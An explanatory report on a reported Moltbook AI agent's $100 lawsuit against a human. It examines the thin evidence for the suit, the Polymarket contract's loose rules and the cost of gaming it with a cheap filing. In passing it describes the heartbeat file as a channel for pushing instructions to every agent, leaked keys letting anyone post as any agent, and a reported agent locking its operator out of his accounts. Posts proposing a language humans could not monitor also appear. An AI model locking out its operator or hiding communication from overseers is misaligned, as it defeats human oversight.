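# The reported $100 lawsuit by a Moltbook AI agent against a human

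## What are Moltbook and the agents that post on it?

In early February 2026, reports spread that an AI agent from Moltbook had sued a human in North Carolina, asking for $100 for unpaid labor. Moltbook, which was then about a week old, is a Reddit-like forum whose rules allow only AI agents to post. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to produce text and to take actions, such as sending messages or filling in forms.

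In the United States, a lawsuit starts with a complaint, a document that states who is suing whom, for what and why. The plaintiff is the party who brings the suit. A dispute over $100 would usually go to a small claims court, a simplified court for modest sums where people mostly appear without lawyers. Traders on Polymarket had also bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by the end of February. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the traders are in effect giving the event a 30% chance.

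### Agents, OpenClaw and operators

A chatbot produces text, and the person reading it decides what to do next. If someone wants to move a dentist's appointment, a chatbot can draft the email, while an agent can send it, read the answer and change the calendar. The agent's model also produces only text, but some of that text is commands. The surrounding program runs each command on the computer and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, an explainer from the University of Melbourne, compares two such commands, editing a Word document and posting to social media.

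Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. The software was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, until Anthropic objected that the name was too similar to Claude, the name of its models. It was then called Moltbot for three days, and Moltbook's name comes from Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, so it can open and manage files there and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to Huamani's *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). The language model it uses usually runs on the servers of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

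Early users got the software to do many tasks, including managing calendars and finances, making purchases, researching on the web and reconfiguring itself for new tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68*. Programmer Simon Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), one of the first descriptions of the site, links to a case in which the software bought a man a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. So agents could already exchange messages with strangers about money when the site opened.

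OpenClaw also keeps notes in files that it reads as it works, which gives an agent a kind of memory between sessions. At set intervals, a feature its developers call a heartbeat prompts the model with a list of recurring tasks, so an agent can act with nobody at the keyboard. But somebody wrote that list, and Petar Radanliev, an AI and cybersecurity expert at Oxford, had this kind of setup in mind when he told the BBC that it was "misleading" to call the agents autonomous. He preferred "automated coordination", as Lichtenberg reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (2026).

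The operator is the person who sets up an agent, gives it instructions and controls its accounts. An agent has no email address or payment card unless an operator provides one. The operator usually also gives it a few personality traits. Some of its personality comes from the OpenClaw software, which loads a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. *The mechanics behind Moltbook*, an analysis by the security company Knostic, quotes the file: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The file also instructs the model to have opinions, which may partly explain an agent's indignant posts.

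### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. His company, Octane AI, sells AI tools, including agents, to online shops, and Lichtenberg raises the possibility that the site was partly an advertisement. Schlicht says he wanted his agent to do something more ambitious than answer emails. He bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw and named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He described the forum he wanted, and the agent wrote the code. The Week, citing NBC News, reports in *Moltbook* that he then left the agent to run much of the site.

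An agent can join Moltbook in a few minutes. Its operator sends it a one-line message with a link to a file on Moltbook's website. The file is a "skill", OpenClaw's term for plain-language instructions for a particular task, sometimes with small scripts attached. The agent follows the instructions to register an account and sends the operator a claim link, and the operator then posts a tweet to prove that the agent is theirs. After that, the agent reads, posts, comments and votes through the site's API, an interface for programs. The web page has no button for writing posts.

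The skill also adds an entry to the agent's heartbeat list. In the version Willison copied, the agent was to fetch another file of instructions from Moltbook at intervals of at least four hours and follow it. Schlicht gave the interval as about half an hour. These visits keep the site busy while operators are asleep. Willison noticed that they also let whoever controls Moltbook's website, or breaks into it, send new instructions to every agent that has joined.

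Humans can't post on Moltbook directly, but they can influence what their agents post. An operator can tell an agent to write about whatever it likes, give it a topic, or hand it a text to publish word for word. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes that operators were doing all three from the start.

Moltbook's topic groups are called submolts, after Reddit's subreddits, and any agent can start one. By its own figures, Moltbook grew very fast. On January 30 the home page showed 32,912 agents, 2,364 submolts and 3,130 posts. Three days later, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 forums.

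The widely reported figure of 1.5 million agents is a poor guide to how many were active. Even if every one of the 124,000 posts came from a different agent, about eleven in twelve accounts would never have posted. Registration was also easy to automate. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database.

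### The first week

Much of what visitors saw was ordinary talk about work. When Alexander made his tour, the most upvoted post was an account of a routine coding job. But the posts that spread were about people, whom the agents call "my human". One agent announced that "my human gave me hands" after its operator let it control his Android phone, and attached a setup guide. A submolt called m/blesstheirhearts collected affectionate complaints about users, and DW reported a thread elsewhere titled "ROAST THE HUMANS". Agents complained about their tasks in m/offmychest, and in m/selfpaid they discussed ways to earn their own income, such as trading. In m/agentlegaladvice, Alexander found posts that appeared hostile to the agent's user.

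People were already sharing jokes about agents suing their humans over working conditions. *Moltbook Mirror*, a February 2 report in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, describes a viral post in which an agent announced that it was suing its human for emotional distress and "unpaid overtime". The agent complained that it had to debug code around the clock and that its owner had called its code "verbose", and it said it had hired an AI lawyer. The report names no court, and it ends its tour of the site with a mock advertisement in which an agent offers its used human for sale as an "expert at scrolling Twitter". *Moltbook* (2026), published the same day on the legal technology site Artificial Lawyer, also mentions screenshots of agents threatening to sue humans.

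Moltbook's instructions and the models' training data can explain the tone of the posts. The instructions include a list of ideas for posts, the first of which, quoted by Knostic, is "share something you helped your human with today", so the phrase "your human" came from the platform. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, told Huamani that the training data contain many Reddit posts and stories about rebellious machines. He said that an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes in it. When a language model is given a forum, a persona with opinions and a prompt about "your human", a complaint about its human is a highly predictable result. A post about unpaid overtime can therefore be explained without an aggrieved machine or a prankster, although this doesn't show who was behind any particular post.

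The other famous product of the first week was a religion, Crustafarianism. It had five tenets, a scripture called "The Book of Molt", its own website and much lobster imagery, since the lobster is OpenClaw's mascot. One of its sayings, "The Pulse is Prayer", made the heartbeat timer into a ritual. A man who said he operated the founding agent claimed that it had started the religion "while I slept". Alexander took this as evidence that individual agents were really doing such things, if the man was telling the truth. The man's word seems to have been the only evidence, and nearly every striking story from Moltbook has the same problem.

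Public reactions ranged from awe to ridicule, and some people expressed both. Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would overtake human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen, and later "a dumpster fire". According to Platformer, the screenshots he first reacted to were fake. Willison considered the site the most interesting place on the internet but also described much of its content as "slop".

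The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, raised concerns about posts proposing an "agent-only language" that humans could not monitor, and about a story in which an agent instructed to save the environment had allegedly locked its operator out of his accounts. The Center also acknowledged that it was often unclear whether an agent, a prankster or both had written a post.

Artificial Lawyer was among the more derisive commentators, asking in its headline whether the whole thing was a farce. David Holtz, a professor at Columbia, estimated that 93.5% of the agents' remarks got no reply, which suggests that the agents interacted too little to resemble a society. Within days, Li (2026), of Tsinghua University, concluded from the timing of posts that humans had driven most of the viral stories.

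### Meta's purchase and the site since

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and on March 10 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quotes Meta's hope for "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. In a statement that appears in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta's spokesperson singled out for praise the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. This suggests that Meta cared more about a register of agents and their owners than about the agents' posts.

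A few days later the terms of service changed. Digital Today reported that under the new terms, agents have no legal rights on the platform and users are entirely responsible for what their agents do. The earlier terms, in force when the lawsuit made the news, had made the agents themselves responsible for their posts. Meta's lawyers evidently did not want wording that implied agents could answer for their own conduct, although a website's terms cannot settle who may sue in an American court. Meta also canceled every agent's access key and made operators verify that they were human before their agents could return.

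As of December 2026, Moltbook is still running and is owned by Meta. On June 6 its home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human behind them. The best record of their activity is *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), which covers the site's public posts and comments from its first day to July 31. Only 183,565 accounts had written anything in that time. Activity peaked in the second week, roughly when the reports of the lawsuit appeared, and then fell. Comments later leveled off, while new posts kept declining.

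Di Ciocco and colleagues found that tens of thousands of accounts made their first and last posts less than two weeks apart, while only hundreds had posts spanning three months or more. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), in a version revised in October, counts about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts. If the two counts are comparable, the agents already on the site have kept posting, but hardly any new ones have joined since the summer.

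## What was filed, and how well is it documented?

Web searches turn up no copy of a complaint, case number or other court record from the North Carolina suit, and no report by anyone who describes reading the papers at a courthouse. The county, the court, the filing date, the names of the agent and the human, the signature and the outcome are therefore all missing. A suit may still have been filed, and someone might find it in the North Carolina courts' online portal, which holds case records that ordinary web searches don't reach.

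### The post on X

Nearly all the known details of the suit come from a single post on X by an account called PolymarketHistory. The account announced as breaking news that a Moltbook agent had sued a human in North Carolina for $100, alleging unpaid labor, emotional distress and a hostile work environment. It added "yes, over code comments", presumably meaning the notes that programmers leave in their code to explain it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post in *Welcome to Moltbook*, a long roundup of the site's first days.

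PolymarketHistory gave no county, date, case number or names, all of which a real complaint would normally include. A claim for $100 would fit the small claims form in use at the time, the North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts' *Complaint for Money Owed* (2024). It has spaces for the county, the file number, and the names and addresses of both sides. The plaintiff ticks a box for "Individual" or "Corporation", states that the defendant lives in the county, and picks one reason the defendant owes the money. The form would suit a claim for unpaid labor well enough, but it would be a poor fit for emotional distress and a hostile work environment, which are complaints about treatment rather than debts of a fixed amount.

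Nothing shows that the plaintiff used this form or that the case went to small claims court. But anyone holding the papers could have named the county in a word or two. Whoever runs the account may have seen a complaint and kept the post short, or may have been repeating something they had read elsewhere.

Mowshowitz didn't vouch for the story. He noted that Polymarket's traders still gave such a suit only a 64% chance, so there was "at least some disagreement on whether that actually happened", and added that it was hilarious either way. He cited no source beyond the post and placed the story among jokes from X about agents' unpaid work, including one about whether the agents would unionize next. Many people probably first encountered the lawsuit as another joke about overworked agents.

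The story of the agent that supposedly locked its operator out of his accounts got much closer attention than the lawsuit. Kat Woods, one of the people who spread it, compiled the evidence for and against it. Mowshowitz examined it at length and guessed that someone had engineered it, but he gave the lawsuit only two sentences. There is no sign that anyone compiled similar evidence about the lawsuit, although it should be much easier to check because courts keep records.

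### The apparent lawsuit in Artificial Lawyer

Artificial Lawyer came closest to the document. Its article of Monday, February 2, mentions the screenshots of agents threatening to sue, then the Polymarket bet, and then "what appeared to be a lawsuit against a human", which a reader had sent in. The writer evidently saw the lawsuit as more than another threat on the forum.

The article's text doesn't name a state, a court or a sum, so the document's connection to the reported North Carolina suit is an inference. It is probably correct, because the two surfaced within days of each other and none of the coverage mentions a second suit. It is less clear whether a court ever received the document. Anyone can type up a complaint and photograph it, and the writer doesn't mention a stamp or file number, which a clerk would normally put on a filed complaint.

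Artificial Lawyer called the reported lawsuit a stunt because an agent has neither personhood nor the status of a company. The writer also called it silly, and asked whether any sensible person would want an agent that files lawsuits at random. The legal argument may well be right that the suit could not succeed, but it doesn't establish who wrote the complaint or whether they filed it. A person can file a hopeless complaint at a real courthouse, and doing so would make a stunt like this more effective.

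Moltbook opened on Wednesday, January 28, so if the document was a genuine filing, the complaint must have reached a court within five days, two of which fell on a weekend. Some news of a suit may have been circulating by that Sunday, when the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn published *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026). The article reports that the probability on Polymarket had at one point "soared to 100%", but it doesn't mention a filing, and its headline implies that a suit had yet to happen.

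Other coverage of the bet did the same. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, on the website Yellow, described legal action as possible within weeks. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted an article, *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human*, whose writer expected an advocacy group, a researcher or a law firm to "engineer a test case". The writer also says Moltbook has 1.5 million agents, a number the site reached only around February 2. So the article probably dates from about the time of the X post or later, and its writer either hadn't heard of the North Carolina suit or didn't believe it was real.

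Scott Alexander's second survey of the site, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), also came out on February 2 and doesn't mention a lawsuit. This is a little surprising, because Alexander was looking for cases in which something on Moltbook had real effects outside it, and a court filing would have been a very good one. His section on labor agitation describes a proposal by an agent called ClaudeAlliance to strike against the companies that supply the models, provisionally on March 1, which two other agents had offered to join. He wrote that even a small strike on that date would make him take the site more seriously.

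The same section suggests that the plaintiff's grievance was unusual among agents. Alexander found that most of them were reluctant to think of themselves as workers, and one had written a post called "Against The Labor Frame". Alexander doesn't mention the lawsuit, but this is weak evidence against it, because he was writing about what agents posted on the forum and could easily have missed news on X or taken it for a joke.

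### "See you in Court, Human"

The viral post about unpaid overtime has caused much of the confusion. The Express Tribune covered it under the heading "See you in Court, Human". The reporter wrote that the agent had officially "filed a lawsuit", using quotation marks around those words, but the screenshot's caption describes the same post as a "viral legal threat". The caption is more accurate, because announcing a lawsuit on a forum doesn't start one, and the newspaper reports no further step except the agent's claim to have hired an AI lawyer.

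Yet the post and the North Carolina suit have almost the same content. The Express Tribune's account of the post includes emotional distress, a hostile work environment and unpaid overtime. PolymarketHistory lists the same claims, but with "unpaid labor" instead of unpaid overtime. The detail about code comments also resembles the agent's complaint that its owner had called its code "verbose". Only PolymarketHistory's version includes the state and the $100.

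This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone may have read the viral post and turned it into a complaint, or the agent's operator may have been behind both. There may also never have been a complaint. PolymarketHistory, or whoever the account was copying, may have mistaken the viral post for a lawsuit, in which case someone must also have made up the state and the sum. People do invent such details for a joke, but the document in Artificial Lawyer makes this explanation less likely.

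The viral post is also poor evidence that any agent had a grievance. Agents on Moltbook often described events that never took place. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found that his agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never happened, and guessed that 90% of the site's anecdotes were made up. Alexander caught an agent claiming that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, when agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks. So the agent in the viral post may never have spent its nights debugging, and the AI lawyer may be invented too.

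A person could equally have written the post or told an agent to write it. When Alexander searched for the prompts that operators had given their agents, he found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral", and an agent could follow either instruction by threatening to sue its owner.

The name on a Moltbook post proved little about who wrote it that week. The site's database was open to outsiders, and the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warned on X that anyone could use the keys in it to post as any agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz obtained such credentials himself. The ownership check by tweet could also fail. An account posing as Grok, xAI's chatbot, passed the check through Grok's real X account, and a person later admitted to using an exploit to set this up.

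Mowshowitz believed that most of Moltbook was "mostly real", but that the more viral an item was, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense. By that standard, a post that newspapers on other continents reported on within days deserves considerable suspicion.

### Indirect evidence of a filing

The best evidence that somebody did go to court is the betting. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, a page that tracks the Polymarket bet, lists recent trades that all imply a chance of about 99% or more for Yes. The bet required a lawsuit in an American court, so the viral post alone couldn't have satisfied it. Anyone with good reason to think there was no such lawsuit could have bought No shares for less than a cent each and made at least a hundred times their money.

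These prices suggest that the market settled on Yes or was about to, although the page doesn't record the official decision. The prices don't show what persuaded the traders. The rules name court records as the main source but also accept a consensus of credible reporting, so a Yes could rest on press coverage. The coverage described above is too thin and doubtful to count as a consensus, which makes it somewhat more likely that the traders had seen a court document.

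Indirect evidence suggests it's more likely than not that someone submitted a complaint in an agent's name to a court in North Carolina. A case number could confirm this in minutes. The details are less certain, since the location, the grounds and the $100 all depend on one secondhand post. There are no reports, or even rumors, of what the court did with the complaint.

| Claim | Best source | Kind of source |
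|---|---|---|
| A Moltbook agent sued a human in North Carolina | PolymarketHistory's post on X, quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook* | Repost |
| The grounds were unpaid labor, emotional distress and a hostile work environment | The same post | Repost |
| The agent asked for $100 | The same post | Repost |
| A document that looked like a lawsuit was circulating by February 2 | Artificial Lawyer | Report |
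| An agent announced on Moltbook that it was suing its human | The Express Tribune | Report |
| Someone filed a suit that met the terms of the bet | Late trades listed by Struct | Trading data, which is only indirect evidence |
| County, court, filing date, case number, parties, signature and outcome | None found | None |

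## What part did the betting market play?

According to Artificial Lawyer, Polymarket opened a market on when an agent would first sue a human, and the apparent lawsuit followed soon after. Jokes about agents suing people were already going around, so the order alone doesn't show that the bet led to the suit. But under the bet's terms, one person could settle it with a cheap court filing, and someone who already held the right shares could have made money that way.

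### The rules of the contract

Polymarket called the contract "Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28". A Yes share would pay $1 if this happened, and a No share would pay $1 if it didn't. According to Polymarket's help page *How Are Prediction Markets Resolved?*, each market follows the rules printed below its list of offers. Those rules, which Struct reproduces, therefore mattered more than the title.

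The market would resolve Yes only if someone filed a lawsuit in an American court, which could be a state small claims court, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on February 28. The filing had to identify the plaintiff as an AI agent associated with Moltbook and make claims against a human rather than a company. The rules set no minimum sum and didn't bar an agent from suing its own operator, or a friend of the operator who was in on the plan. An agent counted as associated with Moltbook if it operated on the site, or if court records or credible reporting described it as a Moltbook agent. Anyone could register an agent in minutes, so this condition excluded almost no one.

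Under the market's rules, "the filing itself is sufficient". A suit would count even if the defendant never received the papers, the plaintiff withdrew it, or the court dismissed it. It would also count if the court struck it because the agent lacked standing (an injury of the kind that entitles a party to bring the claim) or legal capacity (the ability to be a party to a lawsuit at all). Whoever wrote the rules evidently expected such a suit to fail for one of these reasons. Arbitration demands, demand letters and complaints to government agencies didn't count.

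A human or a company could file on the agent's behalf, as long as the papers clearly presented the agent as the plaintiff or the real party in interest (whoever holds the right at stake, even if someone else's name is on the complaint). A human merely using a bot's identity didn't count unless court records or "a consensus of credible reporting" confirmed that the plaintiff was a non-human AI system.

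These two clauses are hard to apply together. In either case, a person may have had the idea, written the complaint and filed it, and the main difference is what the papers disclose. Someone who openly filed for a named agent with a Moltbook account would fit the clause on human help quite well, while someone who signed as the agent and pretended that it had acted alone might fall under the clause on fakes. The rules therefore favored filers who admitted their part, and they contained no test of whether the agent had wanted to sue or had even come up with the idea.

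### The price

Struct counts 1,372 traders, 9,011 transactions and about $663,000 in volume over the life of the contract, or roughly $74 per transaction. Volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so the traders had less than $663,000 at risk at any one time. The market was small by Polymarket's standards. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket itself would launch a US platform by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

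The highest price appears in one of the earliest reports. In an article timestamped 2:13 a.m. on February 1, Wallstreetcn reported that the probability had soared to 100%. If that is Chinese time, it was still Saturday afternoon in New York. Traders can't have been sure of a Yes for long, because other reports from around that weekend give much lower prices. The spike probably came from one small purchase, which can move the displayed price a long way in a new market with few offers.

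*Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* says the price rose from 19% to 45% by midday one day and links the rise to discussion on X. The article is undated, but The AI Times' *Polymarket Bets Surge on AI Agent Lawsuit by End of February* (2026) put the price at about 40% on February 1 and reported that volume had grown by more than 3,000% in 24 hours, so the jump probably happened that weekend. The price was 64% when Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the X post about North Carolina. It was 70% in the article that MEXC reposted and 71% in a piece on the technology site The Biggish, both probably from around February 2.

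The lowest reported price, 14%, is the hardest to fit into the timeline. It comes from PredictLab's *The Silicon Litigant*, an undated blog post that treats Moltbook as a single agent with a legal grievance and quotes experts who may not exist. The post says the odds fell from a peak of nearly 60% as the deadline approached without a confirmed filing. If so, most traders came to disbelieve the North Carolina story, and something later in February must have changed their minds, perhaps a court record or even a different lawsuit. But the post is too unreliable to establish this, and its peak is lower than prices in four other sources. The 14% may equally come from the first days of trading.

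The late trades at near-certain prices on Struct's list probably took place in February, since the page seems to date from June and gives their age as four months. One account paid about $4,453 for 4,457 Yes shares at 99.9 cents each. It stood to earn less than $4.50, so the trade makes sense only for someone who considered the Yes outcome practically official. Several people made long-shot bets on the other side, buying No shares at a tenth of a cent, and most of them spent about a dollar or less.

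There is little evidence to explain why the price moved when it did. Polymarket publishes AI-written explanations of price movements for some of its markets, but Columbia Journalism Review found that these sometimes cite events that never happened. Any such explanation for the Moltbook market would need checking against a court record.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

Polymarket leaves the decision on each market to the users of UMA, a blockchain project that runs what it calls an optimistic oracle. An oracle supplies facts about the world to automatic contracts, and in an optimistic one, a proposed answer stands unless somebody objects.

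A user proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, usually $750, which the user forfeits if the proposal fails. Others then have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the outcome is final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward of about $5, according to PolymarketGuide's independent guide, *How Do Markets Resolve?* A challenger must put up a bond of the same size. According to Polymarket's documentation, the first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote on the answer for about two days.

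According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome. But in 2025 UMA announced a change that would restrict proposals to approved users, because inexperienced users had often proposed answers too early. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported that anyone could still dispute a proposal.

In a dispute, UMA token holders, rather than a court or official, would have decided whether an agent had sued a human, and they may have had money on the answer. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some UMA voters held positions in the same markets they were judging. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the dispute process "messy". The company responds that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote, according to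 Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

The public coverage doesn't include the official resolution of the Moltbook contract, the stated basis for it, or whether anyone disputed it. The late trades strongly suggest that it resolved to Yes. Going by the company's figure, a dispute would have been unusual, although this contract had vaguer terms than a bet on a football score. The absence of a dispute wouldn't prove much about whether the resolution was correct, because a trader with $50 in No shares has little reason to risk $750 on an objection. UMA's proposals and votes are on a public blockchain, so someone could still look up the result. The reasons may be harder to find, since an undisputed proposal can go through without any debate.

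### The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin

A larger dispute later in 2026 shows how much can depend on a contract's wording. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin as an investment, would sell any of it by May 31. Strategy disclosed in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. Holders of Yes shares thought they had won. But after a UMA vote, the market's final review ended in a No on June 3, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

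The dispute was over whether the sale only had to happen by the deadline or also had to be public by then. Polymarket sometimes adds "Additional context" to a contract's rules after trading has begun. Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, allege that it added language to this contract that in effect required public confirmation by May 31. According to COIN360's summary of its analysis, Galaxy Research took the original text to be about the sale itself. That supports the traders' reading, but it doesn't settle whether Polymarket had the right to clarify the rules.

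Wood and Bush sued Polymarket in a New York state court on July 3. According to The Defiant, their claims include breach of contract and deceptive practices, and they want the $1 per share they say Polymarket owes them, plus other damages. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that they also allege Polymarket's method of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

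The Moltbook contract could have run into the same problem. It required a filing by February 28, but didn't require anyone to hear about the filing by then. On a plain reading, a complaint filed on February 27 and found by a journalist in March would be a Yes, but the Strategy traders had relied on a plain reading too. The phrase "non-human AI system" was an even bigger risk. If a person wrote the complaint and an agent contributed only its name, voters could have decided either way without obviously breaking the rules.

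Disagreements like this are common when a yes-or-no contract depends on an ordinary verb. At the 2026 Super Bowl, Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during another artist's halftime show, and traders on Polymarket and Kalshi disagreed over whether she had "performed". The law firm Steptoe counts more than $57 million in trading on the two contracts. The difficulty in the Moltbook contract is the subject of its verb, an AI agent. The verb itself, "sues", looks more precise than "performs", since courts keep records of who has sued.

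### What a filer stood to gain

*Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* mentions that traders had noticed the market could be manipulated, because any filing could produce a Yes regardless of its merit. Suppose someone buys n Yes shares at p dollars each, then spends F dollars to file a suit. If the market settles on Yes, each share pays $1, so the profit is n(1 − p) − F. The filer breaks even when n = F/(1 − p).

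For a small claims case heard by a magistrate, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Costs in civil actions* lists fees of $80 for the court system, $12 for the courtroom and $4 for telecommunications, a total of $96. The sheriff charges another $30 to deliver the papers to the defendant, according to the North Carolina Judicial Branch's *Civil Court Costs* (2019). The bet required only a filing, so a filer who cared only about the bet could have skipped the delivery.

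| Price of a Yes share | Shares needed to cover $96 | Cost of those shares | Shares needed to cover $126 | Cost of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cents | 112 | $16 | 147 | $21 |
| 45 cents | 175 | $79 | 230 | $104 |
| 70 cents | 320 | $224 | 420 | $294 |

Every share beyond these numbers is profit. A filer who bought 1,000 shares at 45 cents would have paid $450 and received $1,000, for a profit of $454 after the $96 fee. But the filer had to buy before the news, because at 99.9 cents it would take 96,000 shares, costing almost $96,000, to recover the fee.

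These figures assume that the fees hadn't changed by February 2026 and that the filer could buy every share at the quoted price. They leave out the value of the filer's time and any court penalty. Buying 1,000 shares in such a small market would probably have pushed the price up, so large profits were less certain than small ones. But North Carolina doesn't collect the fee in advance from people too poor to pay it, so for them even a single share could have covered the upfront cost.

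The most doubtful assumption is that a filing guaranteed a Yes. If the filer thinks a suit has probability q of producing a Yes, the break-even number of shares becomes F/(q − p). With q at 80% and a price of 45 cents, the filer needs 275 shares, costing about $124, to break even on average. At 70 cents, the filer needs 960 shares, costing $672, and has a one-in-five chance of losing all of it. Above 80 cents, no number of shares would make the plan worthwhile. The scheme therefore looked much better on the first weekend, when the price was 19 or 45 cents, than after the rumors had driven it to 70 cents.

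### Did the filer hold shares?

There is no evidence that whoever filed the suit held any shares. The filer's name isn't public, and Struct's list identifies traders only by pseudonyms and wallet addresses. The account that spread the news was called PolymarketHistory. The name suggests an interest in the betting, but it doesn't show that the account's owner had a stake or knew the filer.

It also isn't clear that someone in North Carolina could have traded the contract legally. Polymarket had barred American users since a January 2022 settlement with regulators. It began to return in late 2025 through a separate regulated exchange, but Bloomberg reported that this was then open only to a small group of testers. To place a bet, the filer might have needed a way around the block or a partner abroad. Many people would have managed that, but the obstacle makes a spur-of-the-moment scheme somewhat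 less likely.

The filer probably wasn't mainly after the defendant's money, since few people would spend $96 and an afternoon on a $100 claim they would almost certainly lose. But a wish for attention would explain the filing as well as a bet would. Artificial Lawyer observed that people had made some agents do shocking things so that others would take screenshots, and a court-stamped complaint could serve the same purpose. A lawyer might also have paid the $96 to see how a clerk would react.

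Traders have tried to profit from outcomes within their control. Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, after he traded on contracts tied to his own campaign. He has sued for $15 million, and Kalshi asked the court to dismiss the case on November 30, according to Curcio (2026) in *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*.

Researchers from Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 Polymarket contracts on whether bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. They repeatedly found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the last seconds before a contract settled. They estimated that this shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months (Heid, 2026, *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*). The researchers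 blamed the design of the contracts rather than prediction markets in general.

The Moltbook contract had a similar design flaw, and exploiting it would have taken far less money. To exploit a bitcoin contract, a trader has to move the price on a huge exchange at the right moment, while a filer only needed a clerk to accept a complaint at any time in February. Holders of No shares had no similar way to influence the outcome, because they couldn't stop a stranger from filing.

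### Was the price a forecast of AI behavior?

Some coverage treated the price as news about AI. MEXC's article called it a signal of "the first legal showdown between an autonomous agent and a human", and pointed out that Polymarket's odds had been closer than the polls to the result of the 2024 presidential election. But a trader could bring about a lawsuit for $96, and could not decide a presidential election that way. The article also predicted that somebody would engineer a test case, so its forecast was about what a human would do.

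The AI Times thought the most likely outcome was no suit, because agents aren't legal persons and courts move slowly. Those objections had little bearing on the bet, since its rules didn't require the court to recognize the agent or to do anything after the filing. The article also listed ways the bet could resolve to Yes, including a human filing for the agent and a publicity stunt. A trader who read that list carefully would have paid more for a Yes share than one who read only the legal objections.

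The price may still have partly reflected a forecast of AI behavior, since some traders may have believed that an agent would sue on its own. If everyone had thought a person could settle the bet with a cheap filing, the price should have gone almost straight to 99 cents, but it spent several days well below that. Other factors could also explain a price of 45% or 70%. Filing is a nuisance, the potential profit was modest, and each trader could hope that somebody else would go to the courthouse. It was also uncertain whether a human's filing would count. When the price was 64%, the X post was already out, so traders were partly betting on whether a past event was real.

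The market price was at most an upper limit on the chance that an agent would sue by itself, because it covered every kind of filing that met the rules. A filing by a human, which took a form and $96, was by far the easiest kind to arrange, so a 70% price is compatible with a 1% chance that an agent would sue alone.

A low price couldn't have been a stable forecast. If traders had correctly believed that hardly anyone would file, Yes shares would have been cheap, and someone could have profited by buying them and then filing. A contract on AI behavior would have had to exclude suits that a human planned or filed. To settle it, the voters would have needed the agent's logs, its operator's instructions, and some assurance that the operator hadn't edited them.

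## Could an agent have brought the suit by itself?

Nobody has published the agent's logs or its operator's instructions, so there is no direct record of who did what in the North Carolina case. But the state courts' instructions for filing a small claim give a fair idea of how far an agent could have got without help. Most of the work is filling in forms, which an OpenClaw agent of February 2026 could probably have done. It would have needed its operator's email account and payment card, and probably the operator's signature, and it could not have attended the hearing.

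### Filing a small claim in North Carolina

No one seems to have tested OpenClaw on court filings at that time, so the answers in the table are inferred from what agents were already doing, such as sending email, using websites and making purchases. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that week that the software let bots operate "with limited human oversight".

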